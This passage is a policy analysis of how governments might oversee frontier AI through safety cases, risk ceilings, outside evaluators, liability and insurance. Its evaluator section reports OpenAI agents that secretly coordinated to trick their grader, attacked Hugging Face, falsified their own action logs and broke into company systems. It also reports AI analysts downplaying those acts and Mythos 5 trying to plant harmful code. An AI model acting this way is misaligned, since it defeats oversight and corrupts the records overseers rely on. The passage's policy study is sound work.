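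A law that requires safety cases is principle-based because it sets a goal, such as "keep the risk of catastrophe below this level", and lets developers decide how to reach it. A rule-based law prescribes the steps. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, say that rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but soon go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but cost more to enforce.

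Buhl and colleagues point out that rules seem to demand more expertise from a regulator when it writes them, and principles when it enforces them. A government that can borrow good specialists for six months but can't keep them should therefore prefer rules, provided the specialists know what to write, which they don't for much of AI safety.

For this reason Schuett and colleagues would start mostly with principles and add rules as knowledge grows. They assume that regulators with limited expertise can judge a company's safety practices more easily than they can design better ones. The DeepMind review supports this, since outsiders found flaws in an argument even though they might not have known how to write a better one. But Schuett and colleagues also want close oversight from the start and the regulator's capacity built up urgently. A regulator that adopts the principles without the oversight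 will tend to approve any safety case that is well written. Buhl and colleagues note that in other industries, safety cases suffered badly from errors and confirmation bias when nobody capable reviewed them.

A weak regulator could set rules where experts broadly agree, such as on keeping logs and protecting model weights, and require safety cases only for the few most capable models. Once several safety cases had relied on the same successful safeguard, the regulator could require that safeguard for later models of similar ability.

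### The risk ceiling

The AI Futures Project proposes a legal maximum for risk, which would put a number on "safe enough". The limit could be a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as estimated by outside assessors.

The figure comes from the same worked example as the numbers in Gan's model of the race, with three companies, an 18-month takeoff period and a total risk that strict regulation cuts from 75% to about 40%. Dividing 40% by the number of months would be slightly wrong, because each month's risk applies only if no catastrophe has happened yet. The quantity that adds up from month to month is the cumulative hazard, which for a total probability *P* is

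*H* = −ln(1 − *P*) = −ln(0.6) ≈ 0.51.

Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months, and 0.51 divided by 54 is about 0.0095, or roughly 1% per company per month.

A ceiling that slows companies down will also lengthen the takeoff period. If it lasts 30 months, there are 90 company-months, and keeping the total risk at the same 40% allows only about 0.6% per company-month. If the government left the ceiling at 1%, the total permitted risk would rise to about 59%.

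These numbers are extremely high by the standards of other industries. The American aviation regulator allows at most a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight-hour. A risk of 1% a month is about 14 in a million per hour, or 14,000 times as high, for a far worse outcome. The AI Futures Project calls its own threshold "enormously high". Unlike the aviation limit, that threshold depends on foreign competitors. The project chose it by asking what the United States could achieve alone without falling behind, and would relax it if China sped up.

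### Why a ceiling can reward safer methods

Suppose a company can train its next model by a fast method that creates a 2% risk each month, or by one that needs ten times the computing power and creates a 0.5% risk. Under a limit on research computing, the safer method uses ten times as much of the company's allowance, so the company has a strong reason to choose the dangerous one. A 1% ceiling on monthly risk rules out the dangerous method for every company, so none falls behind a domestic rival by choosing the safer one.

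A ceiling also gives companies a reason to take precautions that a speed limit doesn't reward, such as keeping a model's reasoning readable, monitoring agents more closely, and giving a named person the authority to withdraw a misbehaving model. Each precaution lowers the estimated risk, which lets the company move faster.

The AI Futures Project admits that a monthly ceiling may do little to encourage long-term alignment research, and that it is hard to measure the risk that a foreign state will steal or copy the model.

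### Can a government limit both risk and delay?

A risk ceiling doesn't fix in advance how much lead is lost, because companies must wait until their models are safe enough. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studies whether a government could also promise that no advance would arrive more than a year late. Gan's scenario uses the AI Futures Project's example but raises the ceiling slightly, to about 1.6% per company per month.

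Without safety research, merely running the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If companies put all their computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them would take about 17 months. Companies would have 30 months, counting takeoff and the permitted delay. But nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk. If the research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no rule can meet both the risk ceiling and the limit on delay.

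Gan finds a plan that works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. Companies spend the first year entirely on safety, then develop models at the original pace. By then they have four times as much computing power, so development uses an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. At 69% productivity, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. The plan leaves customers with nothing for 30 months, which no real company could afford. If safety research is as productive as assumed, a plan with smaller losses needs only 7.5 months of preparation, though customers still lose about half the value of the service over the first two years.

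A limit on research computing fixes the length of the delay but leaves the risk uncertain. Under a ceiling on monthly risk, the delay depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. In the scenario, a ceiling that uses 12 months of the lead when safety research goes as expected uses 25 months when the research is half as productive, and 52 when it is a quarter as productive. A government worried about China would probably abandon the ceiling long before 52 months had passed.

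The ceiling also guarantees less safety than it seems to. Companies that stayed exactly at Gan's ceiling for 30 months would have a 77% chance of causing a catastrophe, slightly more than if they had raced. The simulated risk is much lower because early models stay well below the ceiling. A limit on total risk would give a firmer guarantee, but assessors would have to estimate the danger of models nobody had built.

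### Can anyone estimate the monthly risk?

Aviation regulators can check their risk estimates against millions of flights, but AI assessors have no such record, and they would learn little from a year without a catastrophe. If each of three companies ran a 1% risk of catastrophe every month, there would still be a 70% chance of a year without one. If the monthly risk were 0.1%, the chance would be 96%. To be 95% confident that the monthly risk was below 1%, assessors would need about 300 company-months without a catastrophe. That would take three companies more than eight years, during which the models would change many times.

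Assessors could practise on smaller events, for instance by forecasting how often AI agents will evade their controls next month. This would expose the worst forecasters, but someone who predicts small incidents well may still be wrong about an AI takeover.

Current estimates range from medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers to the AI Futures Project's 75%. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100. These figures cover different periods and outcomes, but spreading each over the same 54 company-months shows how much depends on which estimate is used.

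| Total chance of catastrophe | Average risk per company per month |
|---|---|
| 75% | 2.6% |
| 40% | 0.9% |
| 25% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 0.1% |

An assessor who put the risk of full-speed development at 25% would conclude that companies could race and still meet a 1% ceiling on average. The companies might exceed the ceiling only in the last months, when the danger is greatest.

The AI Futures Project would take a weighted average of several assessors' estimates. Suppose three assessors with equal weight put a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.5% and 3%. The average is 1.2%, which is above the ceiling, so the company would have to slow down. If the government used the median of 0.5%, the company would pass easily. Replacing the most worried assessor could also reverse the result, so the choice of assessors matters as much as the ceiling.

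### Pressure from companies and governments

Companies will try to persuade assessors that their models are safe, and they control much of the evidence. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report, the company had the right to veto publication but didn't use it. METR wants to limit such rights to removing sensitive information, but an assessor whose estimate could halt a company's research would face much greater pressure than METR did.

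Governments could abuse the system too. An official who wanted to punish a company could give more weight to pessimistic assessors, and one who wanted to help it could favor optimistic ones. Serious forecasters already disagree more than tenfold, so either choice would be hard to prove dishonest. Using the same weights for every company, as the AI Futures Project proposes, makes it harder to single one out. But this doesn't help if honest officials choose assessors who don't understand the technology.

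The AI Futures Project also warns that a badly run ceiling could displace rules that are harder to cheat. A government could reduce that danger by keeping a cap on research computing alongside the ceiling, at least until the assessors had earned some trust. A company with a flattering risk estimate would then still have to obey the cap.

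## Can independent evaluators supply the missing expertise?

Risk ceilings and safety cases both need expert assessors, and governments employ few of them. Most proposals therefore use outside assessors from non-profits, consultancies or start-ups. How far officials can rely on these assessors depends on who sets the standard, who chooses and pays the assessor, what the assessor is allowed to see, and who acts on a bad finding.

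### Three ways to use outside experts

A developer usually hires or invites an evaluator to test a model or review a report. The evaluator can still be critical, as METR was when it found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. But the developer decides whether to involve an evaluator and what to do about the findings.

Embedded evaluators have continuing, employee-like access to a company. Amodei wants every frontier company to admit a team of them to check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models. He considers this the key step in making it possible to verify any promise to slow down.

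A licensed verifier is a private body that government accredits to check developers against public standards. The idea goes back to 2019, when the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets". Government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license private regulators, and each company would have to buy supervision from one of them. Suppose the government limits how often a company's AI agents may break into outside systems. Each verifier would work out what monitoring keeps agents within the limit and sell that service to developers. Officials could judge a verifier by counting break-ins by its clients' agents, without understanding the monitoring. This works only for harms common enough to count, because a bad verifier's clients could go for years without causing a catastrophe.

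*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes making supervision optional. Several private bodies with different standards and methods would compete for developers, and developers that joined would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would leave much more to government. Under its August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, officials would set the standards and eventually assign some of the verifiers.

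| Design | Who sets the standard | Who chooses and pays the assessor | Access | Who acts on a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired or invited evaluator | Developer and evaluator | Developer chooses; developer or donors pay | Whatever the developer offers | Developer |
| Embedded evaluator | Developer, in its safety commitments | Developer chooses; developer or donors pay | Close to an employee's | Developer, though the evaluator may publish |
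| Licensed verifier in a regulatory market | Government sets outcomes, verifier writes detailed rules | Developer chooses from a licensed list and pays | What the verifier needs to supervise its client | Verifier; government can revoke its licence |
| Licensed verifier in an optional scheme | Competing private bodies under government oversight | Developer, if it joins | What the private body requires | Private body, by withholding its certificate |
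| Licensed verifier with government assignment | Government | Developer chooses one, government assigns another; developers pay through a public fund | Models and safety practices | Government |

### ARI's three phases

ARI's blueprint covers developers that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum standards in five areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control.

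Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every new model's hacking ability before employees use it. A private verifier might eventually judge whether the company ran the tests (compliance), but ARI would always leave it to government to judge whether the tests were good enough (adequacy).

In the first phase, government examiners carry out all the examinations. In the second, a verifier of the developer's choice examines each area alongside them. In the third, the developer chooses one verifier for each area and the government assigns another. An area moves to a later phase only if officials certify that enough qualified verifiers exist, and ARI admits this may never happen. Government examiners always keep a share of the work so that they can check the verifiers. If two verifiers reach markedly different findings, the regulator investigates, and a verifier that acted in bad faith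 can lose its accreditation.

An official can compare two reports more easily than she can judge a model, so she needs less expertise in the third phase when the verifiers disagree. When they agree, both may have made the same mistake, which only an expert would notice. ARI expects government examiners to be short of time rather than competence. But ARI's first phase requires federal experts in all five areas before any verifier can help, and CAISI is still small. If the government can't recruit those experts, ARI's verifiers will not make up for their absence.

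### What three outsiders learned in six days

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much access matters. In late July, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, visited OpenAI's offices to find out why its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, so they spent six days there in all.

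The investigators started with about 285 records of what individual agents had done and thought, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the third visit they had about 1,300, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said it took them until the last day to understand how the agents had organised themselves, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the published account would have missed this.

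The investigators found that agents meant to work in isolation had found a way to communicate and run large joint projects to trick the program that graded their work. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have begun as an attempt to learn how the grader worked.

Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained falsified entries, all of them small experiments. Under any law that relies on developers' logs, an official who checks only that the logs are complete could accept one that an agent had altered.

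OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which covered events only up to 13 July and so left out the following days, when agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, thinks the break-in is probably more important for judging how serious the incident was than the events the investigation covered. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and search the training data for similar behaviour. The investigation at OpenAI did not cover earlier incidents during training.

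The investigators also had far more material than they could read. They gave most of it to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These copies often accepted the attackers' excuses, and in one case their analysis made a plainly malicious act look much less serious than it was. METR did not catch its AI analysts lying, but it is not confident that it would have noticed if they had. More access would not have solved this problem without more people or better tools.

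An evaluator that depends on companies' invitations can have a conflict of interest even if it isn't paid. METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It says that fear of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

### The White House Accord

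On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino describes its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

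The accord has no penalties and names no common auditor, so each company can choose its own. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* adds that the accord gives no clear instructions for carrying out the reviews. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which means the firms under audit will write the tests. If an auditor finds something alarming, no one beyond the company's directors has to act, and the directors must also consider its commercial interests.

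President Trump called the accord "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks credited the companies with accepting responsibility for safety. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. For now, officials have nothing to enforce, so they need no expertise to apply the accord.

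### Embedded evaluation so far

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised in September to let evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access. In early October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

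Anthropic's terms for METR are fairly generous. Since October, six METR employees have had desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified (CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*).

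Other evaluators get less access or less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier may publish without approval but lack employee-like access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks evaluators should have expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, announced in September, is Faculty, which fits the independence condition poorly. Faculty belongs to the consultancy Accenture, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

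A separate METR study at Anthropic, which lasted about 11 weeks, shows what inside access can uncover. METR compared internal data with the company's August risk report and found that the public version "overall understates" how much AI development was accelerating (KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). An official with only the public report would have underestimated this acceleration, which is what most worries people who want to slow AI down. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Even with that evidence, METR warned that its estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled was very uncertain and that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

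OpenAI tried a smaller pilot over the summer. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that a researcher from METR and another from Redwood spent three weeks examining how the company monitors its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

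On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality of the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI says in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that assessors will receive source code, training data and unfinished models, depending on the evaluation.

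These projects are useful but fall well short of Altman's promise. OpenAI often approves the evaluators' team members and chooses which staff they may interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose a refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was the first task Amodei gave embedded evaluators.

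### Boeing and the banks

American aviation shows how a regulator can delegate approval of designs it does not fully understand. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees approve much of an aircraft's design on its behalf. Boeing pays these employees, and it also selected them when it developed the 737 MAX. The aircraft had a new system called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided on pilot training did not learn of the change. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

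A House of Representatives committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much and that Boeing had withheld crucial information. It cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of the deputised employees who answered had perceived undue pressure. Congress then gave the FAA approval over Boeing's choice of deputies and introduced penalties for interfering with them. Independence would not have been enough, because the FAA's engineers, though capable, did not know that MCAS needed their attention. An AI regulator would likewise need enough expertise to know which of a verifier's findings to question.

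Resident bank examiners avoid some of these problems because they work for the regulator and the bank cannot send them away. Anthropic cites them as a model for embedded evaluators, and ARI wants an oversight team like the one the Federal Reserve keeps at the largest banks. Their record is mixed. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that its examiners had been too deferential to the banks. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review found that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough on the weaknesses they had found.

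METR's team at Anthropic is in a weaker position than bank supervisors, because it can publish but cannot give orders. Anthropic concedes that the comparison with banks is imperfect (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that the team's six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

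### Choosing and paying the examiner

Developers that choose their own verifiers can shop for a lenient one. Suppose each of five verifiers has a 20% chance of passing an unsafe model. If the government assigns one verifier, the model's chance of passing is 20%. If the developer can try all five and use the best report, the chance rises to 67%. Also requiring a pass from a government-assigned verifier, as in ARI's third phase, lowers it to about 13%. The calculation assumes that the verifiers make mistakes independently, which is optimistic when most of them learned the same methods.

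There is good experimental evidence that who chooses and pays an auditor affects what the auditor reports. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported on a trial that randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and spot-checked their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories cut their pollution. But nobody can yet recheck a finding about a model's alignment as easily or reliably as an inspector can recheck a chimney's emissions.

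ARI proposes a similar fund, along with regular rotation and limits on moving between verifiers and developers. It would also cap the share of a verifier's revenue from any one developer. If the cap were 25%, a verifier with no other business would need at least four developers as clients. Having several clients conflicts with developers' wish to protect their secrets. One measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A verifier could keep a separate team for each client, as METR already keeps its Anthropic team's work from its other researchers, but it would need more people.

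The shortage of experts may be the hardest objection to answer. With five developers, each examined by two verifiers in each of five areas, ARI's third phase would involve 50 examinations per cycle. If each needed a team of six and all ran at once, they would occupy 300 specialists, on top of the government's own examiners. ARI proposes to ease the shortage by limiting the law to a few developers and handing over one area at a time. Non-profits can at least raise money quickly. METR secured commitments of about $71 million in six months, more than six times CAISI's annual budget. But many of the people it hires could otherwise have worked for a government institute, so some of its hiring only shifts expertise from one overseer to another.

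Evaluators, like government testers, hardly slow a developer down. Leaks are a greater threat to the lead over China. In 2026 attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A small organisation that knew several developers' secrets would be an attractive target for a rival state. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research non-profit, answers that nuclear and aviation companies also have trade secrets and still let outsiders inspect their systems. ARI's blueprint could also delay developers directly, because it recommends halting further development or deployment during any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate. A two-month pause in training would use up more than a quarter of a seven-month lead if China kept its pace.

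David Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, argues against letting the industry police itself. ARI replies that the verifiers it proposes could not write rules or form their own governing body, and that only government could accredit them or penalise a developer. ARI's proposal would answer Karpf's objection if Congress passed it. Currently, an evaluator can only sanction a developer by publishing its findings, and a developer that dislikes them can choose not to invite the evaluator back.

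## Can liability and insurance replace the regulator's judgement?

People injured by an AI system can sue its developer, while an evaluator can only publish a bad finding. A developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, even if no official understands its models. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, points out that the state must estimate expected harm to set a tax on risk, but to use liability it only has to make injurers pay for the harm that occurs.

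### Shavell's four factors

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four factors that decide whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Developers know far more about their models than officials do, which is a reason to let them choose the precautions and pay for mistakes. But developers do not understand the dangers well either, and lawsuits can discourage them from finding out more. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan explains that a developer's own record of a danger can help claimants show that it knew. The court may then add punitive damages, which punish the developer on top of compensating the claimant. Discouraging developers from investigating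 dangers is particularly harmful in frontier AI, because governments depend on them for most of their information.

The second factor, ability to pay, counts against liability when a catastrophe could cost more than a company owns.

Whether anyone will sue depends on the harm. Families have already sued OpenAI over suicides that they blame on its chatbot, but the victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, its logs may show that the attacker used it. If the developer lets anyone download the weights, there may be no record. Ramakrishnan notes that releasing the weights, though riskier, can therefore expose the developer to less liability.

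Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation, because courts act only after an injury while regulators have to supervise everyone. That saving matters when there are millions of drivers to supervise, but much less when there are only a handful of frontier developers.

Shavell concluded that liability suits ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment also need direct regulation. The catastrophic risks of frontier AI resemble those hazards. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that using liability and regulation together is generally best, because regulators know too little and injurers may escape paying for the harm they cause.

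### What a court has to judge

Most injury claims rest on negligence. The claimant must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. The court therefore faces much the same question as a regulator, usually with less technical knowledge. It relies on expert witnesses, and Ramakrishnan expects claimants to have trouble finding them. Many independent testers used to work for developers, may still own shares in them, and need their cooperation to access models.

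Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its model causes, however careful the developer was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, activities for which the law already imposes strict liability. The court still has to decide whether the model caused the harm and how much the harm cost, but it doesn't have to decide what precautions the developer should have taken.

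Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that negligence law fails when a model does something nobody knew how to predict or prevent, because the developer had no precaution to neglect. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can be negligent, as a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to take. A developer that told a jury it had no way to reduce the danger would risk punitive damages.

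Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers would withhold useful abilities. For example, a model that finds software flaws helps both defenders and attackers, but its developer would pay for the attacks and receive only a small part of the benefit from better defence. Courts could limit strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" abilities, but they would then have to decide whether finding flaws in complicated code is one of them, which is the kind of judgement about danger that strict liability was supposed to avoid.

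Ramakrishnan proposes a compromise that judges could adopt without new legislation. When a model does something that would be a serious crime or deliberate wrong if a person did it, a jury could find the developer negligent without expert evidence about the developer's precautions. For example, if Hugging Face sued OpenAI over the July 2026 attack, it would have to prove that OpenAI's agents broke in and caused a loss, but it would not need an expert to explain what OpenAI should have done differently. OpenAI could still try to persuade the jury that it had taken reasonable care.

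### When the company cannot pay

A company with $1 trillion in assets that causes $20 trillion of harm can lose at most a twentieth of that amount. Suppose a safety measure costs $2 billion and lowers the chance of such harm by 0.1 percentage points. It saves society $20 billion on average but saves the company only $1 billion, so the company has no financial reason to adopt it. Weil adds in Noema that once damages would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to limit harm beyond that point.

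Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives such companies better incentives than strict liability, because being careful can free them from paying at all. In one of his examples, a company has $5 billion in assets, could cause $200 billion in harm and can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns show what each programme would cost society and the company under strict liability.

| Safety programme | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Price plus expected harm to society | Price plus company's expected loss |
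|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society does best with the comprehensive programme, but under strict liability the company chooses the basic one. Under negligence, if the court treats the advanced programme as reasonable care, the company adopts it because it can then spend $50 million and owe nothing. But if the court demands the comprehensive programme, the company chooses the basic one and accepts the risk of bankruptcy. In this example, negligence therefore does better than strict liability only if the court sets its standard below the level that is best for society.

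This arithmetic leaves out future profits, reputations and the executives' own safety, which also give a company reasons to be careful, whether or not it is liable.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making companies pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. Courts would add punitive damages in smaller cases, where companies can afford to pay them.

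Suppose a flaw in a company's AI agents creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of the $20 trillion catastrophe, and a 1 in 10 chance of a small accident. The company could pay only $1 trillion after the catastrophe, leaving $19 trillion unpaid, or an expected $1.9 billion a year. If a court awards $19 billion in punitive damages whenever the small accident happens, the company's expected payments rise by that missing $1.9 billion a year.

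The award depends on someone telling the court that the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 10,000. An expert who put it at 1 in a million would reduce the award to $190 million. The court would still have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, just as assessors would under a risk ceiling.

Weil concedes that the scheme can deter only catastrophes that tend to come with smaller, more likely accidents. An engineered pandemic might come without such accidents. Liability also requires that someone suffer a loss. Mythos 5's attempt to plant harmful code during AISI's July test caused no known harm, so a court would probably have awarded no damages, even though the near miss was very informative.

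Companies might also learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil proposes making the award depend on how much preventing the small harm would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. That is fairer, but the court would have to answer another technical question.

### When insurers make their clients safer

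Insurance gives victims a second source of money, but it can make the insured company less careful because the insurer pays, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. Trout works for an AI insurance company, although the company did not fund the research.

Insurers can help only if their clients are already too careless. They must also find it worthwhile to monitor those clients, which is most likely when they have a few large customers and could lose a great deal on each. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. One American study found that drivers who accepted closer monitoring by their insurer became 30% safer.

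If liability law is vague, insurers may find it cheaper to help clients avoid paying for accidents than to prevent them. Some cyber insurers, for instance, have hired lawyers who kept damaging information hidden. Clear, strict liability reduces the incentive to do this. Insurers also do badly when claims arrive decades later, as with asbestos, and when losses come from criminals who change their methods. The second problem limits what insurers could do about the misuse of AI.

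Trout sees considerable potential for frontier AI to cause catastrophic accidents that harm people other than customers. Ordinary product failures reduce a developer's sales, but the risk of a rare disaster does not affect its revenue until the disaster happens. Trout was surprised to find that developers' inability to pay for the damage was not the main reason they would take too little care. Competition for market share matters more, as do safety research that rivals can copy, a reputation that the whole industry shares, and overconfident founders. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash to cover accidents.

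Insurers will not realise this potential unless government intervenes. Existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout would therefore make cover for catastrophic risks compulsory and stop a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer that it owns and that covers no one else. The best insurer would be a single specialist serving the few major developers, preferably a mutual owned by its policyholders.

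An official could enforce a basic insurance requirement by checking that each developer had a policy, though someone would have to set the amount of cover and make sure that the insurer could pay. According to Harvard College (2026), Weil would require more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities, which again means that someone would have to measure those capabilities.

The insurer would make most of the difficult judgements. Trout finds that insurers can price known risks, even with poor data, but struggle with dangers nobody has imagined, and doubts that any other institution does better. An insurer loses its own money when it is wrong, but would have to hire from the same small pool of experts as governments and evaluators.

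Trout also estimates that one company can insure at most about $20 billion commercially, a thousandth of the $20 trillion harm. An insurer would have no financial reason to care about losses above that limit. Its precautions would reduce the worst risks only if the measures that prevent insurable disasters also prevented the larger ones.

### Making developers pay for one another

Pooling liability would raise more money and give developers a reason to watch one another. If five developers had $1 trillion each, together they could pay a quarter of the $20 trillion.

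American nuclear operators already have such an arrangement. Since a 1975 change in the law, they have had to contribute if the damage from an accident anywhere in the country exceeds the primary insurance. But they set up an effective inspection body to police one another only after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, when they also created a mutual insurer and began paying it premiums in advance. An operator must now belong to the inspection body to buy the mutual's insurance, and the operator's inspection results affect its premium. Trout suggests that a payment due only after a disaster is too remote to change behaviour.

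AI developers understand each other's technology better than officials do, so they could make good inspectors. But they also have secrets to protect and a shared interest in keeping premiums low. The nuclear inspectors are backed by a federal regulator that can revoke an operator's licence, and Trout reports an argument that the threat of stricter regulation keeps the system working. This suggests that pooling needs a capable regulator too.

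Mengesha suggests a simpler use of money. A developer would promise in advance what it will do if a particular danger appears, and would lose a bond if it failed to act. An official would have to establish that the danger had appeared and that the developer had broken its promise, but would not have to put a price on the risk.

### Is existing law enough?

Dean Ball would rely mainly on the common law, which judges develop case by case, along with compulsory disclosure. The bill in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* would require the developers that spend the most on AI research to publish how they assess and reduce frontier risks, which could also help claimants. Developers of widely used models would have to publish how they intend those models to behave. The bill would also bar states, for three years, from passing new laws on AI developers' disclosures, pricing algorithms, discrimination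 or mental health. Ball expects detailed government rules on reducing frontier risks to cause more problems than they solve.

Ball's earlier plan for private governance would have protected participating developers from some lawsuits, but Ball has since come to trust the common law more. Ramakrishnan has moved in the other direction. In 2024 he called tort law (the law of civil wrongs) the best way to regulate AI, because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, but he now says that regulation in advance is urgent.

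In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues against using liability mostly to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil thinks legislatures can fix liability's main weaknesses by allowing strict liability and larger punitive damages. Ramakrishnan thinks one would remain, because any liability gives companies a reason not to investigate harm they may have caused.

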